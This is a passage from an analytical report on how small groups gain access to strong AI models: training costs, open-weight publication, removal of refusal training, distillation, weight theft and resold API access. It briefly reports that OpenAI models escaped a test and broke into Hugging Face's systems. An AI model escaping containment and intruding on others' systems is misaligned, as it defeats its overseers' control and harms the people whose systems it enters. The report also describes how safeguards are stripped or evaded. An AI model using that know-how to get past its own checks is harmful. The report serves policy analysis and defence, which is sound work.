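Even at the fastest of these rates, the group would wait a year and a half. The best open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about four months on general tests and six to seven months in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Four months after the first $100 million run, an equal run would still cost about $46 million if costs fall tenfold a year, and about $22 million at MIRI's highest rate with better chips included. By then the group can probably download an equally capable model for free.

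A different budget changes the dates but not the order of events. At r = 10, every tenfold gap between a group's budget and a model's original cost adds one year to the wait, so a group with $1 million would wait two years for the $100 million model and three for one that cost $1 billion. At r = 3, each tenfold gap adds about two years and one month.

The calculation also understates the group's costs, because it covers only the final training run. As Denain and Wu's estimates showed, experiments and other research take up most of a developer's computing budget, and a group would need to do at least some of that research to find out what works. The small group in the example has a thousandth of the leader's money, and even developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing struggle to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considered whether such companies could make up the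 difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' answers. It estimated that training on the answers helps most, perhaps several-fold, but that all three together probably provide less than a tenfold gain. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

Small groups are therefore very unlikely to get recent general capabilities by training their own models from scratch. They will get them sooner by using a model that somebody else has already paid to train. The falling cost of training matters to small groups mainly because it lets more companies build such models, and any of those companies might publish the weights.

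Small groups' own training would matter more for a capability that every developer kept closed and secure. The capability would then stay out of a small group's reach only until training became cheap enough, which would take between two and seven years on most of these estimates. The longer end is more likely because the group would have no stronger model to learn from. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments trying to control AI by watching large computing clusters have to watch ever smaller ones as training becomes more efficient, and that this approach would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

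### Cheap reasoning models

By early 2025, within months of OpenAI's o1-preview, several other developers had reasoning models of their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. That would be a tenfold saving in a few months, but R1 still took more than ten times as many operations as GPT-3, and DeepSeek is an established laboratory. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

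DeepSeek used R1 to make much cheaper models by taking existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and training them further on R1's worked answers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (another name for weights), scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, compared with R1's 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%.

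This last step needs so little computation that a small group could afford it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on R1's reasoning this way. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, about one five-thousandth of the estimate for R1 itself.

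But such a group would be paying only for the last step. Alibaba had already paid to give the Qwen model its knowledge of language, mathematics and science, and DeepSeek had paid to develop the reasoning that the model was then trained to imitate. The results also depended heavily on the size of the Qwen model. The score on AIME fell to 55.5% with 7 billion parameters and to 28.9% with 1.5 billion. The smallest model still scored 83.9% on MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. Cheap further training can bring a narrow skill close to the best available, but it adds much less of the broad knowledge that a small model lacks.

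*Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that training on another model's answers alone is unlikely to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Developers usually also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. This requires more computation, as well as software environments where the model can practise. The cheap reasoning models are therefore good evidence that a small group can improve a capable model it has downloaded, but not that it could build one.

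### Narrow scientific models

The argument about falling costs does not apply to some specialised models, because they never needed much computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that DeepMind's first protein predictor, AlphaFold, took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. At GPT-3's price per operation, that would cost a few thousand dollars. A small group would not have to wait for that cost to fall, which is one reason biological design tools need to be treated separately from general models.

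Cheap computation does not make these models easy to build. A small team of academics took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold's successor, despite limited public information about how it worked. Specialised models also depend heavily on good data from their field, and a group that can pay for the computation may have neither the data nor the scientists to use it.

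## Publication of model weights

A small group that cannot afford to train a strong model can download one as soon as a developer publishes its weights. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that companies almost certainly do not earn back what they spend on the models they give away. They have other reasons to publish, and those reasons affect how long they will continue.

### Why companies give away expensive models

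Publishing a model's weights can bring its developer paying customers. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.5 terabytes, so few organisations can run the model themselves. Most people who want to use it have to pay a host, and the developer is an obvious choice. Z.ai, for example, sells subscriptions that include GLM-5.3, its leading model of August 2026, for $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

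When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and charge less than the developer does. Moonshot tries to prevent this through its licence for Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that a company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3", which gives Moonshot free advertising. Companies can use the model internally without restriction.

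Publication also helps developers that trail the leaders. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model that is slightly worse than Claude or GPT, but they may well want one they can download and change. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have to appear to keep up with the frontier to raise money and win users. The prestige of a strong open release may also help them recruit researchers.

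Some companies profit from what people do with open models. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, publishes models and sells Tinker, a service that customers use to train models further.

Governments encourage publication too. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues saw signs of growing White House support for American leadership in open-weight AI. Downloaded weights also appeal to customers who worry about losing access to a closed model. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) advised companies to check whether they could switch to a self-hosted model, even a slightly weaker one, if a supplier cut them off.

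Many developers also believe in openness. *Open Weight Durability* accepts that their leaders are sincere but predicts that they would publish less if keeping models closed became more profitable. Its main example is Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The article also doubts that a Chinese laboratory would publish a model that beat Claude and GPT.

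If this is right, the lag between closed and open-weight models is partly a business decision. A developer that caught up with the frontier would have less reason to publish its weights, so the best open-weight models might still trail. A shortage of money could also lengthen the lag. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later.

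### Who publishes strong models, and on what terms

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Z.ai and DeepSeek publish models of similar strength. American companies that publish weights include Amazon, Google (Gemma 4), Nvidia (Nemotron), and the smaller Arcee AI. Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

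Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, and Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Both are standard software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the work with very few conditions. Moonshot's licence for K3 is stricter, but its conditions concern large businesses.

A licence does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law. Even large organisations may ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that restrictions can also disappear as a model spreads, because people who upload a modified version do not always keep the original terms.

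### What changes at the moment of release

Özcan and colleagues note that the release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, and copies multiply quickly. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 versions that other people had compressed to use less memory. The number of people with a copy is smaller, since one user may download the files many times.

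Monitoring and account bans still work on the developer's own service, and other hosts may have their own rules. But a user banned by one host can move to another, or rent chips and run the model privately.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which an attacker has no reason to install.

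Refusal training also loses most of its value, because undoing it takes far less work than the training did. Tse and colleagues add that people sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further for a harmless purpose. Someone who removes the safeguards on purpose can publish the modified model, so one capable team can supply many people who could not remove them themselves.

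Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military or criminal uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

A developer learns little about the risk of publishing a model's weights by testing the model with its refusals in place. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a better test, in which researchers train a model for biological and hacking misuse and compare it with other open and closed models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports a similar test, done before the company released Inkling. The company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological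 and nuclear weapons. These versions did no better than comparable open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from models already available.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion is reasonable for one model, but the same reasoning would be a weak rule for the industry, because if every developer compares its model with the best one people can already download, the least cautious developer sets the standard for all the others.

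### Delaying a release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Even so, the company wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected".

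During the delay, Z.ai let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments while it strengthened the safeguards. Only those partners could use the most sensitive features for exploiting flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan code for open-source maintainers. It then released the weights and acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use them.

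OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, with no end date, whereas Z.ai's restrictions lasted only until it published the weights. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to it and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

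GLM-5.3's two-week delay stood out more for the security testing than for its length, which was not long for an open-weight release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. It had also launched Kimi K3 before the weights were ready. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the company was still settling technical details with hosting companies and volunteer programmers.

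Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Later in 2026 it wrote one (Tse and colleagues) with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework recommends full publication only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had maliciously retrained the model. It recommends that developers release riskier models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", such as a severe hacking or biological threat. It also recommends a lower capability threshold for danger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers would still apply these rules to themselves, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

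### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how its model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with further training. The company traced this to security material in the general data it used in a middle stage of training and in its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

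Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system). For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an attack that would make the program run code chosen by the attacker.

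| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own figures on the effect of the cut. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

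Moonshot said that it did not want its release to extend what freely available models could do, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It met that aim on this test, because the released version did not beat DeepSeek's open-weight model, as the uncut version would have. The removal did little to limit what attackers could do, since they could use DeepSeek's model instead.

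The comparison is still valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard. However, the test is private, so outsiders cannot repeat it. It also measures only K3.1 Pro as released, and somebody could train the model on security material again.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Moonshot began removing data late, so K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, started with whatever K3 had learned about security. Filtering the data before pre-training is more promising, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models.

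The best-known study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, removed dangerous documents from the pre-training data and tested whether attackers could restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. Models trained on filtered data resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. Researchers at Anthropic also filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pre-training data in 2025. Their models did worse on tests of harmful knowledge but kept their other abilities.

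Filtering training data still has limits. A filtered model can use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Researchers do not yet know which documents produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or too much. A model that reasons well might also work out some of what the filter removed. And a developer has to filter the data before pre-training, so the method cannot help with models that people have already downloaded.

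Removing dangerous material from training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as protocols and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily deduce. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot's results fit this explanation, since K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after losing the security material. The results do not prove the explanation, because Moonshot did not filter the original pre-training data.

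Another approach is tamper resistance, in which the developer tries to build safeguards so deeply into a finished model that removing them would take almost as much work as training it again. So far attackers have usually managed to remove them. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training often defeats current methods. They report a similar weakness in "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to forget something. Unlearning has tended to hide dangerous knowledge without erasing it, and outsiders have recovered the knowledge with little effort.

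*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that common tests can make these defences look stronger than they are. A defence that resists the attacks its designers tried may fail against a slightly different one. Bengio and colleagues call the research promising but say robust tamper resistance has been difficult to achieve.

Under newer proposals, developers would avoid the problem by publishing less than the whole model. In one, they would train selected abilities into separate modules, which they could leave out of the release. In another, the model would run only after an authorised system decrypted it. Researchers have demonstrated the first only on small models and have not yet shown that the second works on frontier models.

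### The arguments over publication

The case for publication is strongest where people need to hold the weights themselves. A hospital or a law firm may not want to send confidential records to another company. *Open Weight Durability* makes the same point about robots in the home: "I don't want my robot to have access to the internet." A robot that relies on a closed service needs that access, even if the company running the service is trustworthy.

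Supporters of open weights also worry about concentration of power. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise. It says that "the knowledge of what AI should do lives with the people doing the work", and that these people should be able to shape their own models. Open weights also help researchers, who learned how easily refusals fail largely by studying models whose weights they could inspect. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, believes that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

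The sharpest disagreement is about defence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 to decrypt files the intruding agent had left behind. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai made the argument when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield".

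Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, agrees that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

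The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but it is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights, because a developer could give trusted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for registered organisations. However, the developer has to approve a defender before the attack begins, and a small charity or a volunteer programmer may never be approved. Published weights are available to them without anyone's permission, but they are also available to criminals.

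Thinking Machines proposes a middle course, in which a developer keeps the weights on its own machines but lets customers train the model further. The developer can then monitor what customers do and withdraw access. This would serve many businesses and some researchers, but not people who want to keep their data away from the developer or who fear losing access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

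## Distillation, theft and resold access

Even if a developer never publishes its model's weights, another developer can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Obtaining the original model requires stealing the weights, but someone who only wants to use it can buy access through another person's account.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probability that its "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, because its service does not reveal the necessary information. They have to train on the text alone. For a question x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the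 student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A worked solution is better training material than a final answer alone, because the student model also learns the steps. Developers of closed models therefore tend to hide or summarise their models' raw reasoning, and copiers try hard to obtain it. Copiers also use strong models to grade a student model's attempts, write new exercises and clean up training data.

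Distillation helps with some skills more than others. Interconnects expects the largest gains in skills that the copying developer does not yet know how to train independently. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with ordinary models. For the same performance, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training computation on graduate-level science questions and several orders of magnitude less on school mathematics. OpenAI's "mini" models show a similar pattern. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Distilling from a badly matched model can even make the model being trained worse.

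A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was trained to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distilled models became more useful for dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning helps with nearly every task. The report gives no scores for this experiment, so the size of the effect is unclear.

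The copier still needs a capable model to train, the computing power to train it, and researchers who can work out which answers improve it. It also has to pay for its own reinforcement learning, and Interconnects points out that most of the computation there goes to generating attempts by the model being trained.

A small group could afford the text needed for distillation but not the other things the process requires. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on R1's reasoning. At the prices Fortune (2026) reported in July, that many tokens would cost about $18,000 from GLM-5.2 or $60,000 from Kimi K3. But the group could download either model for free, so it would gain little from copying one unless it wanted a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines. Small groups benefit from distillation mainly when a larger developer does it and then publishes the weights.

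### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges (a request and Claude's answer), and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects called DeepSeek's share too small to matter, but estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150–400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 was trained on 20 billion tokens in the stage where such data is most useful.

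On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, also alleged in a memorandum that foreign organisations, mostly Chinese, were distilling American models on an industrial scale (PBS, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. On 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling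 models*, 2026).

Anthropic's September report has the most detailed figures. Its counts of exchanges cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average, which assumes that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
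| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens if its exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed the earlier ones were. The report also accuses two more developers, without giving volumes. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

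None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had not answered a similar accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on it in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the copying while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures against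 any sanctions.

The ministry is right that American developers also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and objects to copying through fraudulent accounts.

The general accusation is probably true. Anthropic says it matched accounts to companies by their network addresses and other technical records, traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and in some cases had confirmation from other firms. However, it has not released the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. If the agencies relied on what American developers told them, their advisory is weaker confirmation than it looks.

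The claim about Kimi K3 has less support. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. OpenAI's president would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before K3 came out, so Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic's September report does not describe Moonshot copying Fable. In the ten days Anthropic examined most closely, Moonshot sent the vast majority of its requests to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models.

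### How much copying shortens the lag

According to the April memorandum, models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this was no longer consistently true. Lebovic tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic and colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on them. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model people had accused Z.ai of distilling it from, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. A much smaller Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some of the scenarios.

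These results contradict the memorandum if it means that a copy must be worse at everything. They are still consistent with American models keeping their overall lead, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1 on the same test. Interconnects describes an earlier case at Anthropic, where the cheaper Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus, largely because the company had distilled Opus so well.

Lebovic's test cannot establish how much distillation contributed. The Z.ai activity that Anthropic documented took place in June and July, after the release of GLM 5.1, so the claim that Z.ai used distillation to build that model remains an allegation. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train both Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, but the large Qwen 3.5 model did very badly on Lebovic's test. Something besides access to Claude must have improved between the two versions.

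Epoch AI's Ho doubted that talent could explain how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and the transformer and reasoning models came from the companies with the most computing power. Distillation is a more convincing explanation, but the evidence for Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving is patchy. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

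If training costs fall r-fold each year, a k-fold saving is equivalent to log(k)/log(r) years of falling costs. At a tenfold annual fall (r = 10), a threefold saving is equivalent to nearly six months and a fivefold saving to more than eight. By this estimate, open developers that now trail by four months would trail by ten or more without distillation. That lag is probably too high, because followers could respond by spending more on computing, and because estimates of r may already include some gains from distillation. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor for Chinese developers, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a time lag.

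Nobody has published the measurements needed to establish how much distillation improves the copiers' models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions against the copiers but accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one developer. Counting exchanges shows how much a company collected, but not how much of that material went into a particular model or what the model would have scored without it. The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the two versions on private tests.

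ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a rough comparison with Moonshot and Z.ai. In 2023 it reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is also much richer than the other two companies, so any difference in how far they lag behind the leading laboratories could have other causes.

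Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, in early results, the defences left copiers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation matters a great deal, developers that depended on Claude should fall further behind in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by only 64 days in November, but that is not yet evidence that distillation matters little, because Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the defences were in place.

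Safeguards against misuse also made it harder to copy hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which Z.ai employees considered less well protected. Safeguards on one model therefore delay copying only until another strong model is available with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

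### Stolen weights

A thief with the weights, the architecture and enough computing power gets the whole model, without the losses of distillation. But if a closed model's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, as Kimi K3's do, copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than three hours, which gives the developer some chance to notice.

Breaking into a well-guarded laboratory is mainly a task for states and perhaps the largest criminal organisations, which have the staff and time that RAND's scale describes. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood accused Chinese companies and state-backed operatives of "increasingly aggressive methods to steal and subvert American AI", including ordinary economic espionage. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that President Trump has ordered US agencies to help protect frontier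 models from theft by foreign adversaries. Neither the testimony nor the order shows that a foreign government has obtained a frontier model's weights.

The best-documented leaks came from people who already had the files, not from break-ins. LLaMA spread in 2023 after Meta had given the weights to approved researchers. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, acknowledged that an employee of one of its early customers leaked a compressed version of an older model in January 2024. In both cases, people with no connection to the developer could then download the files.

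A small group is therefore more likely to receive stolen weights than to steal them, and its chance of receiving them depends on what the thief wants. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give the model to everyone else. A disgruntled employee might post it online, as might extortionists if the developer refused to pay. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who already make this threat with stolen customer data. Such leaks are hard to predict, but a single one would reduce the lag for that model to almost nothing.

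### Stolen accounts and resold access

Resold access has no lag, because the buyer can use a closed model from the day it is released. The seller may have opened accounts under false names or stolen a real customer's API key (a password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense).

This trade was already under way in 2025, when Anthropic found a Telegram bot that let scammers generate messages for dating apps. By February 2026 the company had found a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from people copying models with those of ordinary customers. In April a Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 artificial dating profiles on Claude. The profiles sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Criminals also stole API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other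 organisations.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. If either company forwarded a tester's questions, its own model would have looked more capable than it was. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem, which is a further reason to prefer them when measuring the lag.

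Resold access is less dependable than a downloaded model. The developer can ban the account at any time, and the reseller may keep a record of every conversation and sell it. Requests also still pass through the developer's safeguards. Anthropic found researchers linked to foreign states using Claude through intermediaries for biology work with possible military uses, but judged that its filters had worked well on the subjects they were designed to block.

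The speed of this route still matters for any attempt to delay access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route to a capability as having a constant chance of success per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is

1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) years,

where λ is the yearly rate for each route. Suppose a group would wait a year on average for an equivalent open-weight model, 20 years for a leak, and one month to find a reseller. The rates are 1, 0.05 and 12, so the average wait is 28 days. Perfect protection of the weights would barely change this, but closing the resale market would lengthen the wait to more than 11 months. The numbers are invented and a real open release is less random than the model assumes, but the example shows how the fastest route can make the others almost irrelevant.

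Developers have several ways to limit resale. Anthropic asks users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, and bans those who fail. It also tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can remove the whole network at once. But when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved to another set. Hiding a model's reasoning hinders distillation but does little against resale, because a buyer who wants a program written or a flaw found needs only the answer.

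American companies could detect resellers sooner by sharing what they know. Just Security reports that they exchange little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. It recommends official guidance like the 2014 guidance on cybersecurity. A bill before Congress would require the government to identify providers of fraudulent accounts and the laboratories that use them, and would authorise sanctions against those it identified. Sanctions could hurt a company with foreign customers and bank accounts, but would do less to deter an anonymous seller of stolen keys.

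The strictest control is to sell a model only to customers the developer has already checked. In the cases Anthropic examined between December 2025 and August 2026, criminals and state-linked groups had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Fable was on general sale from June, so its stronger safeguards may explain part of this, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. The company had not yet seen resellers give hackers the same immediate access to these two models as they gave to Opus.

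## What a small group needs to run a strong model

Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running it takes a computer with enough fast memory to hold the weights. The strongest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. A small group can rent a server, pay a company that already runs the model, or use a smaller model.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for the weights follows a simple rule:

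memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format in training. Quantisation, which rounds each parameter to a less precise number, can cut storage per parameter to one byte or half a byte. The table uses half a byte and compares the result with the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card. The parameter count for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comes from TechNode.

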